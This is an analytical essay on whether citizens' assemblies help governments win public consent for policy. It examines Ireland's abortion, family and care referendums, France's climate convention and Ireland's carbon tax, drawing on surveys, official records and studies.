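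This is the cover route, with some reassurance about votes added, and the timing fits. But other things changed in the same period. The 2016 election brought in more legislators who supported abortion rights. Leo Varadkar, who was younger and more liberal than Kenny, became prime minister in 2017 and immediately promised a referendum. Activists had been pressing for change since Halappanavar's death. Ireland might well have voted on abortion within a few years even without an assembly. I think the assembly's clearest effect was on the breadth of the new law. Before its members voted, few people in politics expected a proposal for abortion on request up to 12 weeks, and a year later it was government policy.

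This makes Ireland a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests for anyone hoping to use an assembly to win consent for a policy that experts favor and the public resists. Most voters who had an opinion already wanted the abortion ban gone, and politicians were the ones reluctant to act. Even the 12-week rule, the boldest part of the package, had narrow majority support on the day of the referendum.

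Cunningham and colleagues observe that few opponents disputed the legitimacy of the 2018 referendum result, in contrast to the long quarrel over Brexit, and they attribute this to the size of the majority. The exit poll offers some evidence that the assembly at least did not hinder acceptance. People who voted No and had heard of the assembly gave it an average trust score of 5.44, while No voters as a whole gave politicians 3.75. Only 16 percent of the first group rated the assembly between 0 and 3. But these people had also just voted on the question themselves, and losing by two to one left them little to dispute, whatever they thought of the assembly.

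## Ireland: the family and care referendums lost in 2024

Six years after the abortion vote, an Irish government held referendums on two more proposals that had begun in a citizens' assembly, and lost both. On March 8, 2024, 67.7 percent of voters rejected an amendment to extend the constitution's protection of the family beyond marriage, and 73.9 percent rejected another to replace the constitution's clause on women's duties in the home with one on care. The governing parties supported both amendments, and Sinn Féin, the largest opposition party, did so grudgingly. According to VOA, only one of 39 constituencies approved the family amendment and none approved the care amendment.

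Voters never got to judge the assembly's own proposal on care, however, because the government had put a weaker one in its place.

### What the assembly asked for

The Oireachtas created the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality in July 2019, with 99 randomly selected members and Catherine Day as chair. The members had held one full weekend meeting when the pandemic interrupted them, and from October 2020 they met on Zoom, usually for four hours on a Saturday. They discussed childcare, pay, domestic violence and the number of women in politics, among other subjects, and approved 45 recommendations in April 2021. They discussed the clause on women in the home at only two meetings, whereas the earlier assembly had spent five weekends on abortion.

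That clause, Article 41.2, recognizes the support that a woman gives the State "by her life within the home". It also requires the State to try to ensure that economic need does not force mothers into jobs "to the neglect of their duties in the home". According to the report of the Citizens' Assembly (2023), the organizers first drafted two possible replacements. One recognized the value of care, and the other also committed the State to reflecting that value in its policies. In an online poll, 71 percent of members asked for something more binding. Lawyers then wrote an option obliging the State to take "reasonable measures" to support care, and 80.9 percent of members chose it over a milder one. Members also told parliament in an open letter that they would pay higher taxes, if necessary, to fund their recommendations.

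Of the assembly members, 98.9 percent voted to protect forms of family life beyond marriage. An explicit guarantee of gender equality won 96.6 percent support, but the government dropped it. *Fortieth Amendment of the Constitution (Care) Bill 2023*, a briefing for members of parliament (McLaughlin and Loughnane, 2023), cites a press report that lawyers feared the guarantee could weaken the constitution's existing commitment to equality.

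### Who changed the text on care

In 2022 the Joint Committee on Gender Equality, a cross-party committee of both houses, took up the recommendations. It focused on how to carry them out rather than reopening the debate, and its report *Unfinished Democracy* (2022) called for a referendum in 2023. The committee kept the duty to take reasonable measures but replaced the assembly's phrase "wider community", which it thought had no settled legal meaning.

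The larger changes came in 2023, when the government gave the drafting to a group of officials from every department. The Irish Times' *Official records show costs row over care referendum wording* (2024) describes the group's minutes. In August, the Department of Children proposed the wording "reasonable measures", citing the assembly. Other departments objected that judges might decide how to spend public money, and that the State would probably fall short of this standard where services were already under pressure. Some preferred "shall endeavour", the phrase in the existing clause.

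The government redacted the part of the minutes that would show how the group settled on "strive". But *Referendum wording chosen to avoid a concrete and mandatory obligation files suggest* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports a November note to the finance minister, which stated that the purpose was "to avoid a concrete and mandatory obligation to provide support". A cabinet committee decided the final text on November 20.

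| | Existing clause | Assembly, 2021 | Committee, 2022 | Government, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose contribution it recognizes | Women's | Anyone who provides care | Anyone who provides care | Family members caring for one another |
| Where | In the home | "within the home and wider community" | "within and outside the home and Family" | Within families only |
| What the State must do | "endeavour to ensure" that mothers need not go out to work | "take reasonable measures" to support care | "take reasonable measures" to support care | "strive to support" care |

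The government had therefore weakened the text in two ways, and had softened the duty that members had asked the organizers to strengthen. In January 2024 several opposition parties tried to restore the stronger duty. The Oireachtas' record of the debate, *Fortieth Amendment of the Constitution (Care) Bill 2023* (2024), shows that Ivana Bacik, who had chaired the committee, asked why the wording was so different. She also passed on a concern that recognizing only family care could make disabled people less independent. Another committee member warned that the amendment would struggle to pass. People Before Profit, a small left-wing party, complained that voters could not remove the old clause without accepting the new one.

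The family amendment stayed closer to what the assembly wanted. It would have recognized families based on marriage or on "other durable relationships", a phrase the officials had agreed on by July 2023. The government dropped an early plan to let parliament define the new concept of family, although a note to a cabinet committee warned that the courts would then set the limits case by case.

### Why people voted No

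The Electoral Commission, an independent agency that gives voters neutral information about referendums, paid for a survey on polling day. Ipsos B&A's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024) covers 3,557 people interviewed as they left 185 randomly chosen polling stations. No voters were underrepresented, making up 57 percent of the sample on the family amendment and 66 percent on care, well below their shares in the official results. Ipsos B&A thinks No voters were more likely to refuse an interview. If people who distrust official bodies are also more likely to refuse, the survey understates distrust.

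Interviewers asked people for their reasons and wrote down the answers in full. The table gives the main reasons among No voters. A dash means the reason was not among the most common for that amendment.

| Reason for voting No | Family | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or unsatisfactory wording | 27% | 12% |
| Lack of information or clarity | 16% | 25% |
| No need for the change | 17% | 16% |
| Distrust of government, or a protest vote | 7% | 6% |
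| Fear that the State would do less | – | 8% |
| Worry about carers or people needing care | – | 7% |
| Worry about disabled people's rights | – | 5% |

The Electoral Commission's *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) gives higher figures for the family vote, with 38 percent of No voters objecting to "durable relationships" and 32 percent to confusing wording. Wording is the leading complaint about the family amendment in both sets of figures.

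Only 37 percent of voters rated their understanding of the issues at 8 or more out of 10. The figure was 31 percent among No voters on each amendment, compared with 45 percent among Yes voters on the family amendment and 49 percent among Yes voters on the care amendment. A third of those who voted No on care believed the amendment would erase women from the constitution. The survey counted this as an error, although someone who valued the old clause might reasonably have described its removal that way.

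Television and radio helped 83 percent of respondents form an opinion, newspapers and news sites 69 percent, the Electoral Commission's material 67 percent and social media 50 percent. In the care referendum, 56 percent of Yes voters rated their trust in the Commission's material at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 27 percent of No voters. The Commission's *Voter Poll Final Questionnaire* (2025) did not list the assembly as a source of information, so the survey can't show how many people used it as a guide.

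### Did rewriting the text lose the vote?

David Farrell, who had studied the earlier Irish assemblies, wrote in *The debate* (2024) that the government's "arrogant dismissal" of the assembly's wording had contributed to the defeats.

The survey gives this some support. At most 20 percent of No voters on care cited fear that the State would do less, worry about carers or worry about disabled people's rights, which are all plausible reactions to the government's changes. If all of these people had voted Yes, the No share would have fallen from about 74 percent to 59. It would have fallen to about 50 percent if everyone who complained about the wording had also voted Yes. Up to 37 percent of No voters complained about wording or clarity, so the changes could have decided the result if they also caused about a third of those complaints. That is possible, since opposition members of parliament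 had called "strive" vague.

However, it is hard to put most of the blame on the government's changes, because the family amendment kept the assembly's main idea and still lost by two to one. The care amendment did only six points worse. The two subjects differ too much for that gap to measure the effect of ignoring the assembly, but it doesn't suggest that the effect was enormous.

The assembly's text might not have done better either. A duty that courts could enforce might have pleased carers but alarmed people worried about the cost. Leo Varadkar, the prime minister, argued that elected politicians rather than judges should decide how to spend public money, according to Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality*. That is a respectable objection to the assembly's proposal, and many voters may have shared it. But voters never had the chance to vote for the assembly's version. The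 redesign route depends on the improved policy to earn consent, so a government that removes what the members added can't expect their work to win people over.

### The voters who knew about the assembly

When interviewers asked voters whether it was true or false that there had been a citizens' assembly on gender equality, 47 percent correctly said true, 13 percent said false and 39 percent were unsure. Some of the correct answers must have been guesses. If the 13 percent were guessing, and about as many people guessed right, only about a third of voters knew about the assembly. In 2018, 66 percent said they had heard of the assembly on abortion, though the question was different.

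The figure was lower partly because the pandemic had crowded the assembly out of the news and almost three years passed between the members' final votes and the referendums. Reidy and Suiter's *Devil in the detail* finds that people who knew of the assembly were more likely to support the amendments, but that too few people knew of it for this to have much effect.

However, low awareness of the assembly can't explain the defeats. On the family amendment, 57 percent of Yes voters and 41 percent of No voters knew of the assembly, compared with 60 and 42 percent on the care amendment. Applying these rates to the official results gives a rough estimate of how people who knew of the assembly voted and how those who didn't voted.

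| | Yes among those who knew | Yes among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 40% | 26% |
| Care | 33% | 20% |

So if every voter had known about the assembly and voted like those who did know, both amendments would still have failed. The estimate assumes that No voters who refused an interview were similar to those who agreed to one, but they would have to be very different to reverse the result. It may also overstate the effect of knowing about the assembly, because it attributes the whole gap to that knowledge, and people who follow politics closely may have been more favorable to the amendments anyway. More publicity might have narrowed the defeats but probably would not have prevented them.

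### Unclear wording and distrust

Many voters had no firm view until very late. The Electoral Commission's *Care and Family Pre-Referendum Data Report 2024* (2024) compares people interviewed in late February with others interviewed in the last three days before the vote. Support for the care amendment fell from 47 percent to 34, while opposition rose from 32 percent to 48. For the family amendment, support fell from 48 percent to 41 and opposition rose from 31 percent to 43. In a poll after the referendums, more than half of voters said they had decided in the final week. In the 2018 abortion referendum, by contrast, three-quarters said they had always known how they would vote.

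The guidance route is supposed to help voters who are undecided and unsure what a proposal means. In that respect, 2024 was a better test of the route than 2018, and the assembly appears to have given these voters little help, partly because its advice no longer matched the question. A voter who looked up its recommendation on care would have found a stronger proposal than the one on the ballot paper, and could reasonably have taken that as a reason to vote No.

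The Commission attributed the uncertainty about "durable relationships" to the lack of any plan to define the phrase in law or any explanation of what would change in tax, welfare, inheritance and immigration. It also wanted more time. The government had published the amendments 13 weeks before the vote, with Christmas in between, and some households received the official booklet only three days before it. Before the 2018 abortion referendum, by contrast, voters could read the government's plans for an abortion law. *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* (Glennon, 2024) adds that the constitution had clearly blocked abortion reform, whereas nothing in it obviously prevented the government from helping carers or unmarried families, so it was hard to see what problem the new amendments would solve.

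Distrust probably mattered to more voters than the 6 or 7 percent who gave it as their reason. Among No voters, 66 percent thought the government had done a poor job over the previous four years, compared with 37 percent of Yes voters on the family and 28 percent of Yes voters on care. Distrust and vague wording also reinforce each other, because voters who don't trust ministers to fill in the details later will suspect a trick. The day before the vote, a website published leaked advice in which the attorney general noted, according to The Journal (2024), that the courts had given little guidance on the meaning of "strive".

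This explanation has the most evidence of the three, and it implies a limit on what an assembly can do. Even when members agree almost unanimously on a principle, their agreement doesn't reassure people who want to know how it will affect their pension or inheritance, or make them trust the government that will apply it.

### After the defeat

Day had asked in the assembly's report for a clear explanation whenever the authorities rejected a recommendation. After the referendums, Mary Lou McDonald, leader of the opposition party Sinn Féin, said there was little point in holding an assembly if the government ignored it. According to eolas Magazine, she promised to run both votes again with the assembly's wording if she became prime minister. Farrell, an academic, thought assemblies should continue, but only if they were changed to be more than window-dressing. Neither response committed a later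 government to holding another assembly or following its advice.

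## France: the climate convention after the gilets jaunes protests

In November 2018, protesters in yellow safety vests, the *gilets jaunes*, began occupying roundabouts across France. The government was about to raise the carbon tax, a charge on fuel in proportion to the carbon dioxide it emits. It had also lowered the speed limit on many rural roads from 90 km/h to 80 km/h and cut taxes for the rich. People who drove long distances to modestly paid jobs could easily conclude that they were paying for climate policy while the wealthy paid less tax. The protests dominated French politics for nearly six months. President Emmanuel Macron suspended the tax increase and, according to Grist, announced a citizens' assembly on cutting emissions a few months later.

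Most economists favor a carbon tax because it lets each household and firm find its own cheapest way to burn less fuel. BSI Economics' *French opinions on climate policies* reports that in a survey of 3,000 people in France in February and March 2019, respondents overwhelmingly rejected a carbon tax that would return the revenue to households as a dividend, even though it would have weighed more heavily on the rich than on the poor. The brief attributes this to mistrust of how the tax would really work. Respondents did support other climate policies, such as green investment.

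France was a harder test than Ireland's abortion vote because most French people had just rejected the policy experts wanted, while most Irish voters already supported the change their assembly recommended.

### The promise to pass proposals on "without filter"

The government first organized a "Grand National Debate", which included 10,000 local meetings. When it ended in April 2019, Macron announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate, which a group of activists called the Gilets Citoyens had urged him to create. He promised to send its proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to a vote in parliament or straight into regulations. In return, members had to produce texts that the authorities could use without changes.

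No French president can bind parliament in this way, since parliament can amend or reject any bill. At the members' first meeting, the prime minister had to explain that the government and parliament would still have their say. People also disagreed about which proposals the promise covered. According to Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020), a French think tank report, Macron had only ever meant the most fully worked-out ones. By the summer of 2020 the wording had loosened further. In a question recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de la convention citoyenne pour le climat*, a Socialist member of parliament described the president as ready to open an unfiltered "discussion", which commits a government to much less than a vote does.

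### Who the members were and how they worked

In his letter, the prime minister asked the convention's members how to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent between 1990 and 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". The polling company Harris Interactive recruited the members by phone in August and September 2019. *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?* (Fabre, Apouey and colleagues, 2021) gives the numbers at each stage of recruitment.

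| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Phone numbers generated at random | 300,000 |
| Working numbers that recruiters tried | 96,500 |
| People who answered a call or text | 11,400 |
| People interested in taking part | 4,100 |
| People selected, including substitutes | 191 |
| People who came to the first session | 159 |

Only about 4 percent of the working phone numbers reached someone who was interested, so the panel could easily have been skewed. Harris Interactive set quotas for sex, age, education, occupation, region and type of settlement. Unlike the organizers of Britain's climate assembly, it did not set quotas for views on climate change. Members received €84 a day, plus help with childcare and lost income.

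The panel's skew seems to have been modest. People who had not passed the baccalauréat, the exam at the end of secondary school, made up about 41 percent of members and 50 percent of the population. Members rated the importance of environmental protection at 8.95 out of 10, compared with 7.87 among the public. They were also more inclined to trust other people, but the researchers asked about this only after the convention had begun, and a day of friendly discussion may have increased their trust. Fabre and colleagues judge the panel broadly representative, though somewhat more favorable to climate policies than the public.

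Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022) give the fullest account of the proceedings in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*. They belonged to a group of 30 social scientists who watched the sessions and surveyed members. The organizers planned six three-day sessions, beginning in October 2019, and added a seventh at the members' request. A transport strike and then the pandemic delayed the work, which ended in June 2020. The convention had an initial budget of €4.5 million and cost €6.7 million, while Britain's climate assembly had a budget of £500,000.

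An advisory council of unions, employers and associations hosted the convention, and a governance committee led by two think-tank figures, Thierry Pech and Laurence Tubiana, set the agenda. The organizers randomly assigned members to five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and work. These subjects all concern how people use energy, so members spent little time on how France should produce it, including the role of nuclear power, which the committee regarded as settled.

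Between sessions, facilitators compiled each group's ideas, 19 technical advisers assessed them and six lawyers turned them into legal language. At the next session, the members revised what came back. Giraudet and colleagues know of no other citizens' assembly with this kind of legal help. Such help raises the suspicion that the experts wrote the report, and the observers saw some advisers push measures or dismiss them. But they conclude that members stayed in charge. The proposals on buildings closely followed expert opinion, but the proposed lower motorway speed limit differed considerably from what most experts had suggested.

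The convention's structure did not ensure that members heard balanced evidence. Experts usually spoke in turn, with no chance to challenge one another. Courant, who observed the sessions, reports in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (2021) that a speaker from the ecology ministry had 50 minutes before the whole convention, while one from a think tank that favors shrinking the economy had five. Courant adds that many speakers agreed with the policies under discussion or kept their objections vague, so members could get the impression that there was no political choice to make.

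### The votes on 149 measures

In the last session, members voted on 150 measures grouped into 44 blocks. They rejected one block, a single measure that would have cut the working week from 35 hours to 28 without loss of pay, and approved the other 149 measures. Forty-two of the 43 approved blocks won at least 85 percent of the vote. The other, which would lower the motorway speed limit from 130 km/h to 110, won 59.7 percent. Members then adopted the full report by 95 percent to 5, according to the report itself (Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, 2020).

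These majorities are weaker evidence of support for individual measures than they seem, because members voted on blocks of measures. *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly* (Baumann, 2020) lists what each block contained. A levy of up to 4 percent on company dividends, one of the most disputed ideas in the report, was in a block on financing the conversion of industry that won 95.1 percent. Members could vote against the levy only by also voting against green investment. The block on aviation, which won 88.1 percent, combined the end of many domestic flights with support for research on biofuel. The speed limit had its own block, so its 59.7 percent is one of the few figures that measure support for a single controversial idea.

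Members had also worked on only about a fifth of the measures, those from their own group, and took the rest largely on trust. When researchers asked members to rate their confidence in the other groups' work, the average was 7.8 out of 10. That trust is an achievement among strangers, but it means that a 95 percent vote did not show that all 150 members had weighed the arguments themselves.

Members also did not know whether their proposals would meet the 40 percent target, because nobody had estimated the combined effect. The technical advisers rated each block's effect on emissions from low to high, and shared the ratings only days before the final vote.

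### Dropping the carbon tax

Many people expected the convention to decide whether the carbon tax should stay frozen. At the first session, 53 percent of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising it to limit emissions. At the start of the second session, members gave high ratings to an increase that would pay for other climate measures. A large part of the panel was thus open to raising the tax before hearing the case for it.

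The convention's members never heard the full case for and against the carbon tax, because a few of them angrily interrupted the economists presenting it during the second session. The objectors said they had not come to make up for the government's failures on the tax. One cited a question from the researchers' own survey as proof of a hidden plan to make members endorse it. The researchers had not tested the survey beforehand, and on rereading it they agreed that a few questions could look biased and rewrote them. Nobody raised the tax again after that session, and the special group the committee had planned to work on it turned to financing and the constitution instead.

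Opposition to the tax then grew. In June 2020, members voted on whether to wait five years before discussing an increase. Of the 105 who took part, 57 percent voted to wait and 28 percent voted against waiting. Fabre and colleagues could follow only 28 members between the first and fourth sessions, but among these the number strongly opposed to the tax rose from three to eight.

The members may have judged the public correctly, since proposing the carbon tax behind the gilets jaunes protests might have discredited the rest of their report. But they did not deliberate about it, because a handful of people stopped the discussion and the others let the matter drop. The convention therefore provides no evidence on whether ordinary citizens would accept a carbon tax after a fair hearing, and an Irish assembly had already voted for one. The French convention does show that a government cannot count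 on an assembly to take up a policy that experts favor but that has set off protests, especially if members suspect they were convened to do so.

Members also considered 78 ways of financing their proposals and approved 75. More than 70 percent supported borrowing more, taxing wealth, advertising and unhealthy food, and raising income tax on households with more than €250,000 a year. Members had been slightly less keen than the public on taking from the rich to give to the poor, so a left-leaning panel probably does not explain this support. This is an example of the redesign route, because members had moved much of the cost of climate policy away from the gilets jaunes protesters.

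### Refusing a referendum

The prime minister's letter let members say which proposals should go to a referendum, though Macron had to agree. Several senior figures on the governance committee encouraged them to use this power. The members asked for referendums on two constitutional changes and on making ecocide, meaning severe damage to the environment, a crime. Majorities of 60 to 80 percent voted against holding referendums on the practical measures.

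Giraudet and colleagues heard several reasons. Some members argued that the public would be less "enlightened" than they had become. Others expected people to use the vote to punish Macron, whatever the question. Someone suggested letting voters choose from a menu of measures instead of accepting or rejecting a single package, but this did not persuade the others. Many also dreaded having to campaign, which they had never agreed to do.

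Members who make the first argument come close to admitting what Cristina Lafont accuses assemblies of. If people who have not deliberated are unfit to vote on the proposals, members are asking them to obey laws they are not expected to understand. The second argument is much stronger, because voters in Ireland's 2024 referendums who thought the government had done a poor job were more likely to vote No, and Macron was unpopular with the people whose protests had led to the convention.

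The decision also fits the way members saw their job. At the first session, only 19 percent said they would speak for the wider public, while 36 percent said they would speak for themselves. The public sent about 3,400 suggestions through the convention's website, but members used almost none of them because they already had too much to read and found the suggestions too narrow to fit into a coherent plan. From the sixth session, the committee kept the group discussions and drafting confidential to protect members from outside pressure. These choices were reasonable for people trying to finish a 460-page report, but together they left the public with little part in it.

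The refusal also meant that the members' most important proposals went to the government and parliament without a public vote. The referendums they turned down would have been easier to hold than the ones they requested, because a change to the constitution needs parliament's approval before a referendum and the practical measures did not.

### Three vetoes and a weaker law

Macron received the members at his palace on June 29, 2020, and accepted 146 of the 149 proposals. He rejected the other three, using what he called "jokers". He said that the proposed change to the preamble of the constitution would place nature above civil liberties, that the dividend levy would make France less competitive, and that the motorway speed limit would repeat the mistake of lowering the limit on rural roads.

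Macron's vetoes did not consistently follow public opinion. An Odoxa poll found 74 percent against the motorway limit (Equality by Lot's *The French overwhelmingly support the proposals of the Climate Convention* (2020)). But in an Elabe poll, 83 percent supported the levy, described as a 4 percent tax on big businesses to pay for the environmental transition (Equality by Lot's *60% of the French perceive the Citizen Climate Convention as legitimate* (2020)). The levy was also one of the clearest responses in the convention's report to the mandate's demand for social justice, which was meant to prevent another revolt.

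Macron rejected more of the convention's proposals than he had announced. Members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but he reduced the threshold to two and a half. He refused the referendum on ecocide and said he would rework the idea with the government.

Ministers then rewrote the proposals that needed legislation and put them into one large climate bill, which they sent to parliament in February 2021. *An Analysis of the Climate Bill*, by Foulon and Delage of the French climate consultancy Carbone 4, compares the convention's measures with the bill's May 4 text, before the Senate had examined it.

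| Subject | What the convention asked for | What the bill contained |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic flights | End them by 2025 where a train takes under 4 hours | End them where a train takes under 2.5 hours |
| Homes | Require owners to renovate thoroughly | Energy audits at sale, and a ban from 2028 on renting out the least efficient homes |
| Advertising | Ban it for the most polluting products | Ban it for fossil fuels |
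| Public canteens | A vegetarian option every day from 2022 | Required in state canteens from 2023, optional for local authorities |
| Packaging | Half of products sold loose by 2030 | A fifth of floor space in larger shops by 2030 |
| Airports | No new airports or extensions | Nothing |

According to Foulon and Delage, the rule on flights would affect only five routes, all unprofitable for Air France. The government estimated in its own study that the bill would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target it had given the convention. The High Council on Climate, an official advisory body, suggested that the true figure was lower.

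The members met by video for the last time in February 2021 to grade the government's response. They gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10 overall, and 2.5 for how far it would achieve the 40 percent cut fairly. About 20 members seem to have voted zero on almost everything as a protest, but leaving out their ballots would raise the overall grade only to about 4.2. Natura Sciences (2021), a French environmental news site, lists the grades by subject, from 3.4 for housing to 4.1 for the way institutions work. The same members gave 7.6 to the idea that citizens' assemblies can improve democracy, so they blamed the outcome more on the government than on the method.

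Parliament passed the law in July 2021, after members of the lower house had proposed more than 7,000 amendments. The last referendum still under consideration would have added the protection of biodiversity and the fight against climate change to the first article of the constitution. The Senate would not accept the change and Macron gave up the plan, so French voters never voted on any of the convention's proposals.

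### How many proposals survived

Counts of the convention's success vary so widely that both admirers and critics can find one to suit them.

| Count | What it judges | In full | Modified or in part | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French government, February 2021 | Its own action so far | 75 (50%) "implemented" | 71 (48%) "under way" | 3 (2%) |
| Foulon and Delage | The bill of May 2021 | 18 (12%) | 105 (70%) | 26 (17%) |
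| Courant, June 2021 | The bill and executive measures | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | The fate of the recommendations by 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The last row comes from *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), a study commissioned by the European Climate Foundation. The study gives two of the figures, and the 29 percent is the remainder. The campaign group European Alternatives gives a different count from spring 2021, with 15 proposals effectively implemented, or about 10 percent.

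The independent counts from 2021 put the share of proposals that survived intact at 10 to 12 percent, but they disagree about how to classify the rest. Foulon and Delage found that the bill had dropped 17 percent of the proposals, and a month later Courant put the figure at 53 percent. Little can have changed in a month, so the gap must come mostly from definitions. For example, Foulon and Delage describe an advertising ban that had shrunk to cover only fossil fuels, while Courant lists the ban on advertising polluting products among the ideas that the government had excluded. Both descriptions are fair, because a weakened proposal can count as partly adopted if any trace of it remains, or as rejected if it would no longer do its job.

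Another reason the government's count differs is that the government considered a proposal under way once it had started work on some version of it. On that basis, only the three vetoed measures had failed, and the rule on flights counted as progress.

The share rose to 20 percent by 2025 partly because more time had passed. Many decrees had not yet been issued when the law passed, and later budgets and laws could add to the total. But the 2025 count may also include measures that would have been adopted without the convention. For instance, members asked for a carbon charge on goods entering the European Union, which depended on EU institutions and other member states as much as on the French government. The 2025 standard, "implemented", may also be looser than the 2021 standard, "as is".

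Averchenkova and colleagues conclude that the convention had more influence than people generally assume. Since 71 percent of proposals had survived in some form, this is true if people assume figures like Courant's, but not if they assume Foulon and Delage's, which already put the total at 83 percent in 2021. Averchenkova and colleagues make a stronger case that the convention influenced the political agenda, finding that several proposals had not been part of the established political debate until the convention took them up.

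They also find that the government preferred incentives to regulation and was more responsive to detailed proposals, so the lawyers' work probably helped. But the government did not support every incentive that cost money. Members wanted to cut the sales tax on train tickets from 10 percent to 5.5, a measure unlikely to provoke a revolt. According to Réseau Action Climat, a network of environmental groups, the government opposed this during the debate on the 2021 budget.

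All these counts weight every proposal equally, although the obligation to renovate homes mattered far more for emissions than a website with train and bus times. The government's own estimate that the bill would achieve half to two-thirds of the target is a better measure of what remained of the proposals.

### What the wider public knew and thought

Fabre and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people in April and May 2020, before the convention published its proposals, and another 1,000 in October and November, when the proposals had been in the news for months. The share who said they knew very well or fairly well what the convention was rose from 22 to 42 percent. The share who had at least heard of it rose from 69 to 81 percent.

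Most people who had heard of the convention knew little about it. The researchers asked them all to describe it, read each answer, and rated only 7 percent as good in the first wave and 10 percent in the second. An answer could qualify as good just by mentioning 150 randomly chosen people and 149 proposals. In the autumn, only 23 percent knew that the convention had published any measures, and about as many believed that it had not.

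Even so, 58 percent of respondents across the two waves agreed with more negative statements about the convention than positive ones. Critics mostly saw it as a show the government had put on to end the gilets jaunes affair. In the autumn, 49 percent of those who had heard of the convention said its members were not representative of the French, and two-thirds of this group thought it had too many environmentalists or government supporters. Giraudet and colleagues report 74 percent for the same question, probably because they leave out people who had no opinion.

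Fewer than a third of the public were confident that randomly chosen citizens could deliberate productively on complex subjects, compared with 87 percent of the convention's members. Yet about half of the public supported a permanent assembly of 150 such citizens with a veto over laws, and fewer than three in ten opposed it. Fabre and colleagues suggest that people may trust parliament even less, or may want ordinary citizens to block bad laws without writing new ones.

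Elabe's poll was more favorable. Soon after the proposals came out, 60 percent said the convention had the legitimacy to make proposals in the name of all citizens, and 39 percent said it did not. Among people aged 18 to 24, 78 percent said it did. The polls don't necessarily conflict, because someone can accept that 150 people are entitled to make proposals and still doubt that they are typical or that the government will listen. Elabe also asked before ministers rewrote the proposals, and Fabre and colleagues found that criticism grew between their two survey waves as it became clear that Macron would not keep his promise.

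In surveys by Fabre and colleagues, a majority supported every convention measure except the motorway speed limit. Support was above 65 percent for the measures that members had put forward for a referendum. In the Odoxa poll, 62 percent of people who had heard of the proposals supported them. Vernaillen, in *French Citizens want a referendum on climate measures*, reports that 81 percent wanted a referendum on the most important measures.

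### Popular measures, but few people persuaded

Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the convention created consensus among its members but failed to generate significant support among the broader public. In the same article, they also report public support of more than 65 percent. These findings can both be true if the public already liked the measures and the convention had little effect on that support.

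Surveys suggest that the convention did not win the wider public over to climate policies. Awareness of it nearly doubled between the spring and autumn of 2020, so support should have risen if its work was persuading people. Instead, support fell for all six policies that Fabre and colleagues asked about in both surveys, by about four points on average. At least some members of the convention did change their minds considerably. Among the 28 whom the researchers could follow, the share in favor of denser building in cities rose from 28 percent at the first session to 60 percent at the fourth. Denser building was one of the six policies that lost public support.

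The comparison can't isolate the effect of the convention, because the two surveys were six months apart during a pandemic, and support might have fallen further without it. Twenty-eight members are also very few. Still, nothing in the French data suggests that many people took the convention as a guide, and most knew too little about it to do so.

Fabre and colleagues draw a more favorable lesson from the same surveys. If most people supported nearly everything the convention proposed, it had represented them well, whether or not they realized it. They also found that the public and the members ranked climate policies in much the same order, and that the measure the members approved most narrowly was the one the public rejected. Politicians could therefore have learned a lot from the convention about what the country would accept.

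But the proposals were popular partly because members had left out the carbon tax and proposed raising much of the new money from companies and the wealthy. Most people opposed only the motorway speed limit, which would have made every long journey slower for ordinary drivers. The French case therefore shows that an assembly can find climate policies that people already like, but it is not an example of an assembly winning consent for a policy that people had been resisting.

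Courant blames the government for the disappointment because ministers removed or weakened proposals that voters would have approved. Courant reports that some members regretted trusting the government and voting against referendums on most of their proposals. The broken promise explains the members' anger and probably some of the public's, but not all the distrust, which was already widespread in the spring of 2020, before Macron had vetoed anything. People doubted the convention because they doubted the government that had convened it. In an Odoxa poll that summer, 73 percent expected, correctly, that the government would enact only a small part of the proposals.

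Courant argues that a referendum might have repaired the link, but Giraudet and colleagues point out that Macron could still have filtered the questions and that support might not have lasted through a campaign. Irish polls have overstated the Yes vote by nine points on average. A measure with 65 percent support could survive a drop of that size, but not a collapse like that of the Irish care amendment in 2024. French voters were already very distrustful, and a package of dozens of technical measures would have been harder to explain than a single clause.

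Giraudet and colleagues recommend that governments state in advance how they will respond to an assembly's proposals. The French authorities drew a simpler lesson from the climate convention. When they planned the next convention, on assisted dying, a senior official of the host council told the organizers that members would not write a law this time.

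## Climate assemblies in Ireland, Britain and other countries

An Irish assembly voted for a carbon tax two years before members of the French convention shut down discussion of one. The assembly, still chaired by Mary Laffoy, had already dealt with abortion when it turned to climate change in the autumn of 2017. Parliament had asked it how the state could make Ireland a leader in tackling climate change. The question was ambitious, since the country was on course to miss its 2020 European emissions target by a wide margin.

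### Ireland's carbon tax

Members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent two weekends on climate change, compared with five on abortion, and voted on 13 recommendations. Even the least popular, a carbon tax, won 80 percent of the vote, according to the assembly's report to parliament (2018). Members were voting on whether they themselves would pay more tax on carbon-intensive activities, which is harder to agree to than a tax in general.

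They attached conditions: the state should spend the money only on the move to a low-carbon economy, for example on insulating homes; the poorest households, about 400,000 that received a winter fuel allowance, should not have to pay the increase; and the tax should rise gradually each year. These conditions addressed in advance two common objections to carbon taxes, that they hurt the poor and that nobody knows where the money goes.

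Ireland already had a carbon tax of €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the vote did not change it quickly.

| Date | What happened | Tax per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Assembly votes for higher carbon taxes | €20 |
| July 2018 | Climate Change Advisory Council, an official expert body, recommends €80 by 2030 | €20 |
| October 2018 | Budget leaves the tax alone | €20 |
| March 2019 | Parliamentary committee backs €80 by 2030 | €20 |
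| October 2019 | Budget raises the tax | €26 |
| June 2020 | New coalition, including the Green Party, agrees on €100 by 2030 | €26 |
| December 2020 | Finance Act sets yearly increases up to €100 | €33.50 |

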